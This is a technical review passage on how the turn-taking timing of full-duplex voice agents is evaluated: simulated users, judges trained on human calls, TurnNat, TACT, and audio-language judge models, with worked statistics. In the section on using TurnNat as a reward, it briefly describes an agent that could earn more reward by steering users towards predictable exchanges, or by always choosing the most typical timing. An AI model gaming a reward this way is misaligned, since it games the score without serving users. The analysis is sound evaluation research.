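How closely the simulated partner resembles a person also matters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which studied text conversations, scored simulated users on how closely they matched real ones. The best scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for humans. The study also found that a reward based on correct task completion had little relation to the quality people perceived. In spoken conversation, a simulated user can also differ from a real one in its timing.

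### What fixed audio still does better

Fixed audio gives every agent the same user, so if two agents score differently on a clip, the user's behaviour can't be the reason. Researchers can compare agents clip by clip and repeat the same test on later models. Live conversations diverge as soon as two agents answer differently, and an agent that completes the early steps quickly may face harder ones that a slower agent never reaches.

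Simulations recover some of this control. In τ-Voice, a fixed random seed repeats the same background noises and dropped audio, but the language models' replies still vary from run to run. Kim and colleagues could exactly reproduce conversations between PersonaPlex and MiniCPM-o, but not conversations with Raon-SpeechChat, which has no seed setting. In about 5% of its sessions, Raon-SpeechChat also spoke fluent nonsense unrelated to its own text, and the researchers had to record those conversations again. Even an exactly reproducible conversation can be repeated only with the same two agents, because a new agent will say something different and get different replies.

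Recordings can also contain real human speech, whereas these examiners and simulated callers use synthetic voices. After building the live examiner, Lin and colleagues went back to fixed human recordings for Full-Duplex-Bench-v3. Network delay and the load on the companies' servers still varied, so conditions weren't identical.

*DuplexAct* uses a compromise to test behaviours that depend on what the agent is doing. The user's interruption is a recording, so its words and sound are the same for every agent, but GPT-5.4 chooses when to play it. The model follows a transcript of the agent's speech, checks once a second for a suitable moment, and plays the recording anyway if it doesn't find one in time.

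In this test, all ten agents eventually stopped for at least 94% of the interruptions. Their median time to stop ranged from 0.96 seconds for Moshi to 5.20 seconds for Raon-SpeechChat. The test sets no deadline for stopping, so an agent could pass by finishing what it had to say. Moshi stopped fastest, but in about 29% of the cases the researchers could check, it started talking again well before the user had finished.

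The compromise doesn't make conditions fully equal, because an interruption counts only if it begins while the agent is speaking. The published figures imply about 98 valid attempts for Moshi and 195 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

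## Scoring timing with models trained on human conversation

In most of the tests covered so far, researchers decide in advance what the agent should do at each point, but an unscripted conversation has no predefined correct responses. One solution is to train a model on recordings of people talking, so that it can estimate what a person would probably do next at any moment, and compare the agent's behaviour with that estimate. This avoids the need for a separate rule for every situation, but it treats typical human timing as good timing.

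### A judge trained on telephone calls

*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge of this kind on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which American strangers discussed assigned topics. Every 40 milliseconds, the judge uses the last 30 seconds of audio, with both voices mixed, to estimate the probability of each of five events in the next 40 milliseconds: the current speaker continues, the other person takes the turn, the listener backchannels, both compete for the turn, or nobody speaks.

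On new Switchboard calls, the judge had about a 92% chance of giving an event a higher probability when it was about to happen than when it was not. On two other collections, the chance was about 91%. This measure is lenient when events are rare. Turn changes scored only 54.8 out of 100 on F1, which counts both missed events and false alarms.

Arora and colleagues use thresholds to convert the probabilities into labels, because a probability doesn't show whether an agent chose well. They chose the thresholds whose labels best matched what people did in a separate set of calls. The last column shows how often the label matched when people took the action and when they did not.

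| Situation | The label favours | if this | exceeds | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pauses | speaking | P(turn change) − P(continue) | 0 | 81% / 76% |
| User has the turn | a backchannel | P(backchannel) | 0.1 | 72% / 75% |
| User is talking | interrupting | P(interruption) − P(continue) | −0.45 | 77% / 73% |
| User interrupts the agent | yielding | P(turn change) − P(continue) | −0.1 | 61% / 57% |

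The threshold for interrupting is negative because interruptions are rare. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to interruption and 0.6 to continuation, the difference is −0.4, and the label still favours interrupting. The label therefore means that an interruption is unusually likely at that moment, not that most people would make one.

The last column shows the match with the choices that speakers made during the calls. Arora and colleagues call this agreement with human judgments, but nobody listened to the calls and rated those choices, so a caller's rude interruption counted as correct.

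The researchers then applied the judge to conversations between people and agents. Eleven participants, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talked to Moshi for about four hours and to a chain of separate programs for a little over three and a half. Six speakers also talked to GPT-4o for 2.6 hours. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often each agent's choices matched the judge's labels, beside the figures for people in the Switchboard calls.

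| Agent's choice | People | Moshi | Chain of programs | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks when the user pauses | 81% | 89–94% | 84–89% | 71–89% |
| Lets the user continue after a pause | 76% | 49–57% | 38–48% | 63–81% |
| Interrupts | 77% | 31–42% | 12–33% | too few |
| Backchannels | 72% | 23–63% | 0–60% | too few |

Most of Moshi's interruptions came at moments when the judge model rated an interruption as unlikely. Moshi also often stayed silent when the user had probably finished. This fault did not show in corpus statistics, where Moshi's gaps looked close to human ones. When users interrupted Moshi, they got the floor only 17% of the time, compared with 64% in the Switchboard calls.

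The first row misleadingly suggests that Moshi chooses when to speak better than people do. The published figures imply that the label favoured speaking in about 62% of the relevant silences in Moshi's conversations, compared with about a third in the human calls. A label that favours speaking so often will match most of Moshi's replies and count many of its silences as errors. The difference may arise because people ask an assistant more questions than they ask a stranger on the telephone, or because the judge mislabels a kind of conversation absent from its training data.

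### What the judge inherits from its training calls

A judge trained on one collection of conversations may score every conversation by the habits of those speakers. Arora and colleagues found that the other person spoke after 16% of the silences they examined in Switchboard, but after 33% in recordings of people doing a task together. Jiang and colleagues counted 0.86 interruptions per minute in Switchboard and between 1.50 and 2.64 in the six types of conversation in TurnBench, although the two counts used different methods.

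Jiang and colleagues also tested the Switchboard-trained model on TurnBench. The model detected between 81% and 85% of turn endings in every type of conversation, about as many as voice activity projection. It detected only 57% of interruptions, from 50% in collaborative discussions to 69% in storytelling, compared with 94.5% for voice activity projection. The gap is partly due to the Switchboard model reporting interruptions after a median of 0.21 seconds instead of waiting almost a second. The objection is therefore stronger for interruptions than for turn endings.

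Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have introduced bias and that the judge's match with human choices is often below 80%. But researchers could use the same method with a better judge.

### Predicting the next two seconds

Voice activity projection models can learn from any two-person recording because they need no labels for turns or backchannels. *Voice Activity Projection* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022) trains a model to predict when each person will be speaking over the next two seconds, which are divided into bins of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. The later bins are longer because the more distant future is harder to predict. For each person, a bin is marked 1 if they speak for enough of it and 0 otherwise.

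Each of the two speakers has four bins, and each bin is 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, or states. The model gives each state a probability. If the user is about to finish and the agent is about to reply, the likely states have the user speaking only in the early bins and the agent only in the later ones. For a backchannel, the agent speaks briefly in an early bin and the user is still speaking in the last one.

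Earlier models predicted each bin separately, which loses information about how the two speakers affect each other. Suppose the user has gone quiet, and either the user will resume or the agent will reply, with equal probability. Separate predictions would give each speaker a 50% chance of speaking. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both speak and a 25% chance that neither does, although neither outcome is possible here. A model that predicts whole states can give 50% to the user alone and 50% to the agent alone.

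Ekstedt and Skantze found that predicting whole states helped most with backchannels, raising the F1 score from 0.685 to 0.723, but made no significant difference to predicting who would speak after a silence. Researchers make such predictions by adding up the probabilities of the relevant states. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) uses this method to predict turn changes, backchannels and the length of the next utterance, without training the model on labels for any of them.

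### TurnNat's score for a whole conversation

*TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) uses the 256 states to score recordings with a model trained on 250 hours of natural conversation. At each moment, the model assigns a probability to the state that followed in the recording, and a low probability means that the timing was unusual. For example, a long silence after a user's question would produce low probabilities, because people normally answer sooner.

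TurnNat focuses on moments when someone starts or stops speaking. It first joins stretches of one person's speech that are no more than a second apart, if the other person is mostly silent in between, and drops any that last less than 200 milliseconds. The start and end of each remaining stretch are boundaries. A *boundary unit* is the two seconds before a boundary. Each prediction covers the next two seconds, so the predictions in a unit also cover what happens just after the boundary.

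For each moment in a unit, TurnNat calculates the negative log-likelihood,

$$\ell_t = -\ln p_t(c_t)$$

where *cₜ* is the state that followed and *pₜ*(*cₜ*) is the probability that the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over the unit is the boundary's score, and the score for the conversation is

$$m = -\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tail}\right)$$

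The mean covers all the boundaries, and the tail is the average of the worst quarter. Because of the minus sign, a higher score indicates more natural timing. The invented clips below have only three boundaries each, so the tail is just the worst boundary.

| Clip | Boundary scores | Mean | Tail | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timing | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −2.75 |
| One badly timed reply | 2.0, 2.5, 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.75 |
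| Slightly unusual throughout | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −3.50 |

The last two clips have the same mean, but the one with a single serious mistake scores much lower on the tail. Without the tail, one bad interruption among dozens of ordinary exchanges could have little effect on the score.

### Finding an edit and agreeing with listeners

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs of clips from real conversations, each clip 20 to 25 seconds long. Each pair had an original clip and a version whose timing they had changed in one of five ways. *Matched-pair accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher. The *concordance index* compares every original with every edited clip, including those from unrelated conversations, and gives the share of comparisons in which the original scored higher. Guessing would give 50% on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

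The researchers also played 150 of the pairs, 30 of each kind, to three native English speakers and asked which clip had more natural turn-taking.

| Edit | Matched-pair accuracy | Concordance index | Majority of listeners chose the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply delayed by 1.2–2.0 s | 95.0% | 0.619 | 86.7% |
| Reply moved 1.2–2.5 s earlier | 92.5% | 0.713 | 70.0% |
| Reply removed | 84.5% | 0.609 | 86.7% |
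| Other speaker's turn inserted in a pause | 81.0% | 0.628 | 70.0% |
| Two or three backchannels added | 87.0% | 0.813 | 76.7% |
| All | 88.0% | 0.676 | 78.0% |

The 88.0% is the share of pairs in which the score favored the unedited clip, not its rate of agreement with listeners. Listeners chose the original in only 70.0% of individual judgments and 78.0% of majority votes. A score that favored the original in every pair would therefore have disagreed with the majority on 22% of them.

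The overall figures don't show how often TurnNat and the listeners chose the same clip. If TurnNat's accuracy on the 150 pairs was also 88%, it chose the original in 132 of them, while the majority of listeners chose the original in 117. Agreement could then range from 66%, if listeners preferred the original in all 18 pairs TurnNat got wrong, to 90%, if they preferred the edit in all 18. The table gives some reason for caution, because TurnNat detected early replies more reliably than missing ones and listeners did the reverse. But with only 30 pairs of each kind, the difference among listeners could be due to chance.

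Some of the votes against the original were probably noise. If each listener had an independent 70% chance of choosing the original in every pair, a majority of three listeners would choose it 78.4% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. With more listeners per pair, the majority might therefore have chosen the original more often.

Editing can also leave audible artefacts. Listeners rated the early-reply clips 0.70 points less natural than the originals on a five-point scale, but also 0.67 points worse for artefacts. Across all five edits, naturalness fell significantly more than artefacts increased (0.68 against 0.29), so artefacts are unlikely to explain the whole result.

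### Using the score as a reward

The concordance index of 0.676 means that an edited clip outscores an unrelated original about a third of the time. The score depends on how predictable the conversation is as well as on whether anyone made a mistake. For example, a natural but lively conversation with boundary scores of 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 would have a final score of −5.25, lower than the −4.75 for the clip with the badly timed reply in the earlier table.

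This would be a serious problem if developers rewarded an agent for passing a fixed score, or compared agents that had talked to different people. The agent could get a higher reward by steering users towards predictable exchanges than by improving its timing. GRPO avoids part of the problem because it compares responses to the same context. But the clips in a matched pair differ by only one edit, while an agent's responses to the same context can differ in their words, length and number of boundaries. The 88.0% therefore probably overstates how well TurnNat would rank an agent's responses.

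A likelihood score also discourages variety. Suppose that after a certain kind of silence, people reply at once 70% of the time and wait 30% of the time. An agent that always replies at once has an average negative log-likelihood of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. An agent that varies its timing as people do averages 0.61, which is worse. Training an agent to optimise this score would push it towards the most common choice every time, even where waiting was better.

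*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits training to the moments that matter for timing, using short windows around annotated speaking events, without using a likelihood as the reward.

### Scoring silence and overlap by intent

TurnNat scores a long silence the same whether the user wanted an answer or time to think, unless the model's predictions differ between the two cases. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) makes the user's intent an explicit part of the score. Its benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 episodes from five collections of human conversation, with some synthetic speech added. At least three annotators label what the speaker wanted at each decision point, and a language model's estimate gets 30% of the weight in the final probabilities.

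| Speaker's intent | When people respond, if they do | Chance of no response |
|---|---|---|
| Wants an answer | about 0.4 s after the turn | 5% |
| Invites reflection | about 1.9 s after | 40% |
| Asks a rhetorical question | about 2.6 s after | 85% |
| Is holding the floor | about 3.0 s after | 90% |
| Invites a backchannel or help | usually before the turn ends | 45% |
| Has abandoned the turn | about 2.8 s after | 50% |

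The score compares the time at which the agent starts speaking with the range of times at which people respond. For each moment from 2 seconds before the end of the turn to 5 seconds after it, *P*(*t*) is the share of people who would have responded by then. The penalty is

$$\int_{-2}^{5} w(t)\,\big(P(t) - \mathbf{1}[y \le t]\big)^2\,dt$$

where *y* is the agent's starting time and the term in bold is 0 until the agent starts and 1 afterwards. The weight *w*(*t*) is larger at times when people often respond to that intent. If annotators disagree about the intent, *P* is an average over the possibilities. Dividing the penalty by the total weight and subtracting the result from 1 gives a timing score between 0 and 1.

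Suppose a user says "So the thing I wanted to ask" and goes quiet. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below weights every moment equally and assumes that all human responses come at one typical time, 0.3 seconds if the user wants an answer and 3.0 seconds if the user is holding the floor.

| Agent's action | User wants an answer | User is holding the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Replies after 0.3 s | 1.00 | 0.38 |
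| Says nothing for 5 s | 0.39 | 1.00 |

TACT also scores response length and penalises overlap, but it exempts backchannels and barely penalises an overlap that begins when the other speaker sounds nearly finished.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested 11 systems. The best, GPT-Realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people and 0.18 for a system that never responds. The systems replied far too readily. People responded within a second to 78% of turns that sought an answer but only 7% of rhetorical ones, while Moshi responded that quickly to 95% to 97% of both kinds. The systems were also too slow when an early response was welcome. People started 63% of invited backchannels before the turn ended, PersonaPlex started 14%, and every other system started fewer than 6%.

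The rankings also changed, with Moshi falling from second place on a combination of Full-Duplex-Bench's measures to tenth on TACT. This drop reflects how the researchers combined the measures as much as the measures themselves, since Moshi had already done very badly on the original pause test.

TACT's strongest support comes from a comparison with human judgments of 1,280 episodes. Shamsaie and Modarressi grouped the episodes into 88 combinations of system and condition, and the rank correlation between TACT and the human judgments was 0.81. It was 0.46 for the combined Full-Duplex-Bench measures and 0.39 for latency. A simpler version of TACT that used intent but kept pass-or-fail time limits reached 0.62, so both the intent labels and the continuous timing seem to help. Averaging over about 15 episodes per group removes much of the noise, so agreement would probably be lower on single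 responses, which is the level at which a reward has to work.

Annotators also knew how the conversation continued when they labelled intent, so they could easily recognise that a speaker who went on talking had held the floor. Their agreement on intent was reasonable (0.73, where 1 is perfect), but it might have been lower if they had heard only the audio available to the agent up to that point.

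The score also leaves some incentive to be typical. Shamsaie and Modarressi prove that a forecast matching the full human range of timing gets the best possible score. But they score a single starting time in each episode, and the penalty is smallest if the agent starts once half of people would have responded, or stays silent if fewer than half would respond at all. An agent that always did this would get a better timing score than people, because people's timing varies.

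### Whether an assistant should time its turns like a person

All these scores use human behaviour as the standard, and some evidence suggests that models of human behaviour improve conversations with machines. Skantze and Irfan (2025), in *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, had 39 people talk to two versions of a robot for seven minutes each. One version waited for silence before preparing a reply, while the other used voice activity projection and a text model of turn endings, both trained on human dialogue.

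| Measure | Waits for silence | Uses models of human dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Robot turns that interrupted the user | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Median response latency | 2.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 9 | 27 |

Three participants had no preference. The versions also differed in other ways. The silence-based version could not be interrupted and showed a red light when it was not listening, which some participants found distracting and others helpful. The other version began preparing replies before the user had finished. The robot's own timing was still far from human. Its median latency was several times the usual gap between human speakers, and it produced no backchannels. The study therefore shows that a model of human conversation can help a robot tell when a person has finished, but not that the robot should copy human timing.

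Skantze and Irfan similarly distinguish between what is likely to happen between people, which the models forecast, and what would be best for an agent to do. People may not want a robot to behave like a person.

*DuplexGen* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption more directly by asking people what an AI should do. Its 248 annotators read the text of a user's speech a piece at a time, without seeing what came next. At each point, five annotators chose whether the AI should listen, backchannel or take the floor. The conversations covered teaching, planning, interviewing, negotiation, persuasion and social chat.

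Annotators wanted the AI to take the floor about 5.6 percentage points more often and backchannel about 5.3 points less often in the competitive scenarios, which included social chat, than in the cooperative ones.

The researchers then trained some models on about 2,400 Switchboard conversations and others on the annotators' choices in 120 dialogues. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from new annotations, with 0 being a perfect match. If three of five annotators chose listening and one chose each of the other two actions, a model that gave listening a 90% probability and the others 5% each would have a divergence of 0.31.

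| Size of model (parameters) | Switchboard only | Annotations only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1.260 | 0.465 |
| 4 billion | 0.752 | 0.616 |
| 14 billion | 1.472 | 0.994 |

The Switchboard models were further from the annotators' preferences in 17 of the 18 combinations of model size and scenario. The exception was social chat with the middle-sized model, where the difference was small. The Switchboard models predicted more silence and fewer backchannels than the annotators preferred.

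Some of this gap may come from the question annotators were asked. An annotator can consider a backchannel acceptable at ten points in a story where a listener would make only two or three, and Switchboard records only the ones that listeners made. The annotators also read text, so they could not hear the intonation or the length of a pause. But neither problem explains why they wanted different behaviour in a lesson and a negotiation.

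In a listening test, Kim and colleagues compared PersonaPlex with versions trained on 1,623 hours of synthetic conversation based on the annotations, one version for each scenario. Listeners rated the naturalness of the turn-taking at 3.69 out of 5 for the new versions and 3.56 for the original, a small but statistically significant difference. Ratings for the teaching scenario improved most, from 3.37 to 3.75, while those for interviews did not improve. The test included no version trained on the same amount of ordinary human conversation, so the gain might partly reflect the extra training.

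Human recordings were still useful as a starting point. The two larger models matched the annotators most closely when trained on Switchboard first and then on the annotations. A scorer could likewise learn the general patterns of conversation from recordings of people, then adjust to a few hundred judgments about the agent's particular job.

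## Language and audio models as judges of timing

Developers give a judge model a conversation and a plain-language description of good timing, and it returns a score or picks the better of two agents, usually with reasons. They can adapt the description to an agent's purpose, which is harder with a model trained on human conversation to estimate how unusual a silence is. A judge model can also take account of meaning, so in principle it could accept a delay in one context and penalize it in another.

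### Reading a transcript or hearing the audio

Some judges read a timestamped transcript, as in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the DuplexPO training method, also uses such a judge. Each line of the transcript gives the speaker, the words, and the start and end times to a hundredth of a second. The judge can use these times to detect, for example, that an agent began speaking 0.4 seconds before the user finished.

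A judge that reads transcripts depends on the speech recogniser that made them. If the recogniser misses the agent's quiet "mm-hm", the judge has no record of it. The transcript also leaves out intonation. "I went to the bank" can sound finished or unfinished depending on its pitch, but the text is the same.

An audio judge receives the recording itself, including intonation and loudness, but has to work out the timing on its own. It may also lose the separation between channels. According to Google's undated developer guide, *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API*, Gemini combines multiple channels into one and represents each second of sound as 32 tokens. One token every 31 milliseconds is fine enough for most timing questions, but merging the channels can hide quiet backchannels. Newer versions of Gemini may handle audio differently.

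Some researchers avoid judge models altogether. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026), a study of training for interruptions and backchannels, argues that transcript judges agree only moderately with people about turn-taking. It cites an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and a figure below 80% from Arora and colleagues. The second figure is weak evidence about transcript judges, because the judge Arora and colleagues used predicts events from audio.

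### A judge trained to find timing errors

Chen and colleagues' Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model (ACL, July 2026) is an audio judge built for full-duplex conversation. Its error taxonomy has a timing axis and a content axis. The timing axis contains the four errors described earlier, from barging in during a pause to ignoring an interruption. The content axis covers replies that don't fit the context, such as "interruption amnesia", as when a user interrupts to change two tickets to three and the agent still books two.

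For each conversation, the model writes one passage of reasoning about content and another about timing, then gives a single score, which is 1 if content and timing are both acceptable and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose a pass-or-fail score partly because human annotators apply it more consistently than a five-point scale. They also argue that users call a conversation bad if either part goes wrong. However, a score of 0 doesn't show whether the content or the timing failed.

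The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts audio, and trained it in three stages.

| Stage | Training material | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,904 synthetic samples | finding events such as backchannels, marking who speaks when, transcribing with times |
| 2 | 2,670 written analyses | reasoning about content and timing separately, then giving a score |
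| 3 | 3,513 synthetic and 389 real samples | giving the correct score, through GRPO |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the analyses for the second stage from timestamped transcripts, so the audio judge learned partly from a transcript judge. In the third stage, the audio judge writes four evaluations of each conversation. Each evaluation earns 0.5 for following the required format and 0.5 for a score that matches the label. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so an evaluation that cites a late reply when the agent had interrupted still earns full marks if it follows the format and gives the correct score of 0.

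The table compares the trained model's accuracy with that of two general models, which had no special training for the task.

| Test set | Recordings | Dual-Axis model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar to the training data | 273 | 98.5% | 56.0% | 74.7% |
| Synthetic, from other sources | 233 | 96.1% | 57.1% | 67.8% |
| People talking to people | 53 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 66.0% |
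| People talking to machines | 44 | 77.3% | 68.2% | 61.4% |

The trained model's accuracy falls from 98.5% to 77.3% on real conversations between people and machines, which are the ones an agent's developers care about. It judged 34 of those 44 recordings correctly, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 27 for Gemini. Its lead of four recordings over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. The recordings are also unusual because seven participants deliberately tried to provoke roughly equal amounts of good and bad behaviour, so faults in ordinary use might be less obvious.

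Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed.

| Training | Synthetic, similar to the training data | People talking to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | 76.6% | 72.7% |
| All three stages, synthetic data only | 97.5% | 56.8% |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 96.0% | 38.6% |
| All three stages, with real data | 98.5% | 77.3% |

When it used only synthetic data, the third stage raised accuracy on synthetic tests by 21 percentage points but lowered it on real human-machine conversations by 16 points. The model had apparently learned features of the synthetic recordings that real ones lack. Skipping the first stage hardly changed accuracy on synthetic tests but left the model worse than guessing on human-machine conversations. A high score on synthetic conversations is therefore poor evidence that a judge will work on real ones.

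The model seems better than the general models at naming a fault. In a test with 40 examples, it chose correctly between no error, a content error, reacting too readily and reacting too little 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for Gemini and 37.5% for GPT-4o. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were faulty conversations that it labelled as correct. In one recording where the agent interrupted the user, Gemini described the change of speaker as "immediate and natural", and GPT-4o reported "no notable interruptions".

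Human experts compared the three models' written reasoning on 40 conversations. They preferred the trained model's in 22 (55%) and Gemini's in 16 (40%), but 40 conversations are too few to show a reliable difference.

Chen and colleagues did not test the model as an online reward, which scores an agent's new responses during training. They say they lacked the resources. Their claim that the model is suitable for this use rests on its accuracy as a judge.

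A pass-or-fail reward also becomes less informative as the agent improves. If an agent passes 90% of the time and each GRPO group has four responses, all four will pass in about 66% of groups (0.9⁴). The responses in those groups will have identical rewards, so the computation spent on them will be wasted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be too sparse and suggest scoring content and timing separately.

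### Why accuracy misleads when faults are rare

GPT-4o scored 92.5% on conversations between people, apparently the best result on real recordings. Nearly all of those conversations were fine, so a judge that passed every one would score about as well.

Chen and colleagues also report *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to faulty and good recordings however rare one of them is. For the faulty recordings,

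$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of faulty recordings that the judge failed, *FP* the number of good ones that it failed and *FN* the number of faulty ones that it passed. The same formula, with the roles reversed, gives a score for the good recordings. Macro-F1 is the average of the two.

The published results for GPT-4o and the trained model imply that three to five of the 53 recordings were faulty. The figures in the table are based on an assumed count of four.

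| Judge | Faulty recordings caught | Good recordings failed | Accuracy | F1, faulty | F1, good | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 4 | 0 of 49 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 4 | 1 of 49 | 92.5% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Dual-Axis model | 3 of 4 | 6 of 49 | 86.8% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o caught only one faulty recording, and its accuracy matches that of a judge that ignores the audio. The trained model caught three, so its macro-F1 is higher despite its lower accuracy, but the difference in faulty recordings caught is only two. Gemini's published macro-F1 of 0.42 is impossible with 35 correct verdicts out of 53, so one of those two figures is probably a mistake.

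Six of the nine recordings that the trained model failed were good. If a judge like this were used to train an agent that already behaved well most of the time, most of its penalties would fall on conversations with nothing wrong.

### Moving the agent's speech by one second

A judge may respond to the words even when it is told to assess only timing. The DuplexPO paper tests its own judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 26 telephone conversations. The researchers moved all of the agent's speech one second earlier or later without changing the words. The judge read the original and shifted versions in random order and chose the one with the more natural timing.

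| Agent's speech | Judge preferred the original | Judge preferred the shifted version | Share for the original | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second late | 18 | 8 | 69.2% | 0.076 |
| One second early | 21 | 5 | 80.8% | 0.002 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the judge had chosen at random. The result for early speech is strong evidence that the judge uses the times. The split for late speech leans in the same direction, but its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

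The paper concludes that the judge is more sensitive to early speech than to late speech, as people are, and uses this to support a stricter penalty for early replies in its own reward. But the two results differ by only three conversations, which could be due to chance. Early speech may also be easier to spot in a transcript, because the agent's start time comes before the user's end time. The researchers did not ask people to make the same comparisons.

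One second is also a large change, about five times the most common gap between human speakers. The delay applied to everything the agent said, so the judge had many chances to notice it. A judge used as a reward usually has to score one response, where the difference might be 0.3 seconds. The judge still chose the late version in 8 of 26 conversations, so it would probably do worse on a single response with a smaller delay.

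In the paper's main comparison, the judge also received summary statistics, such as the total time the agent overlapped the user, which the researchers removed for the shift test. The trained agent was always the second candidate in that comparison, so any bias towards the second candidate would have helped it. The shift test doesn't rule out that the statistics or the order influenced the main result.

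### Agreement between audio judges and people

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, July 2026) compared a large audio-language model (LALM) judge with three human raters. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 209 recordings came from a customer-support agent, and the researchers had added defects to 57 of them. The judge and the human raters scored each recording from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions.

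Three of the eight dimensions partly concern timing, but none measures whether the agent spoke at the right moment. *Speaking-rate adaptation* measures whether the agent matches the caller's pace. *Interruption audio quality* mostly covers clicks and distortion when the voices overlap, and *audio clarity* covers dead air among other faults.

The study is more useful for its lesson about measuring agreement. Raters can agree often simply because they give nearly everything the same score. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

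$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the recordings. In the invented example below, two people each rate 100 calls as pass or fail.

| | Half the ratings are fails | Nearly all are passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the call | 45 | 90 |
| Both fail the call | 45 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
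| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second column, the raters never fail the same call. Their 90% agreement is no better than chance, because two people who each failed five calls at random would usually agree on about 90 of the 100.

The real ratings show a similar pattern on some dimensions. The last column compares the judge with the average of the three people, and the two columns before it compare the people with one another.

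| Dimension | Average human rating | All three people within 1 point | Alpha among the people | Judge within 1 point of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 4.88 | 88.5% | 0.04 | 92.3% |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 50.7% | −0.15 | 90.9% |
| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 67.0% | 0.03 | 89.0% |
| Speaking-rate adaptation | 4.03 | 54.5% | 0.08 | 48.8% |
| Interruption audio quality | 3.20 | 17.7% | 0.05 | 60.3% |

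Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alphas to ratings that cluster near the top of the scale, and argue that raw agreement is the better guide. This is a reasonable explanation for accent handling, where almost every rating was high. It doesn't explain the low alpha for interruption audio quality, where the ratings were spread out and all three raters came within a point of one another on fewer than a fifth of the recordings. The raters disagreed about the audio itself, so there was no clear human standard for the judge to match.

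It is also easy to score within one point of the human average. The average human rating for accent handling was at least 4 on 203 of the 209 recordings, so a program that always gave a score of 4 would have been within one point on at least 97% of them, compared with 92.3% for the judge. On speaking-rate adaptation, the same program would have reached at least 66%, compared with 48.8% for the judge.

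One of the added defects was a single silence of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in the agent's speech. The judge lowered its audio clarity rating by at least a point in two of eight such recordings, and the average human rating fell by that much in one. This isn't necessarily a failure, since one short silence in a whole call may not justify a lower rating. But these silences are about as long as the pauses and gaps that a timing judge has to assess.

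Two newer models followed human ratings of interruption audio quality more closely than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Its rank correlation with individual raters was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated speaking-rate adaptation 1.44 points lower than people did on average, so switching to it could lower an agent's score even if the agent hadn't changed. A constant offset like this wouldn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, but it would affect any reward based on a fixed passing score.

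### Why a good ranking can be a noisy reward

A judge can be right about which system is better on average and still be wrong about many individual responses. *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) measured both for judges of animated agents. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed, and two people watched videos of seven systems in the same 67 conversational situations, each lasting 20 seconds. They rated whether the character's gestures suited moments such as backchannels and interruptions. Because the ratings concern the timing of movement, the study doesn't test judgments of when an agent speaks.

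| Correlation between | Across the seven systems | Across single clips |
|---|---|---|
| One judge and one person, averaged over the four pairings | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| The judges' average and the people's average | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| The two people | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Averaging explains most of the difference between the columns. Suppose one agent is truly 0.2 points better than another, and the judge's error on any clip has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the judge scores one clip from each agent, the better agent gets the higher score 61% of the time. If the judge scores 67 clips from each, the random errors mostly cancel and the better agent gets the higher average 99% of the time.

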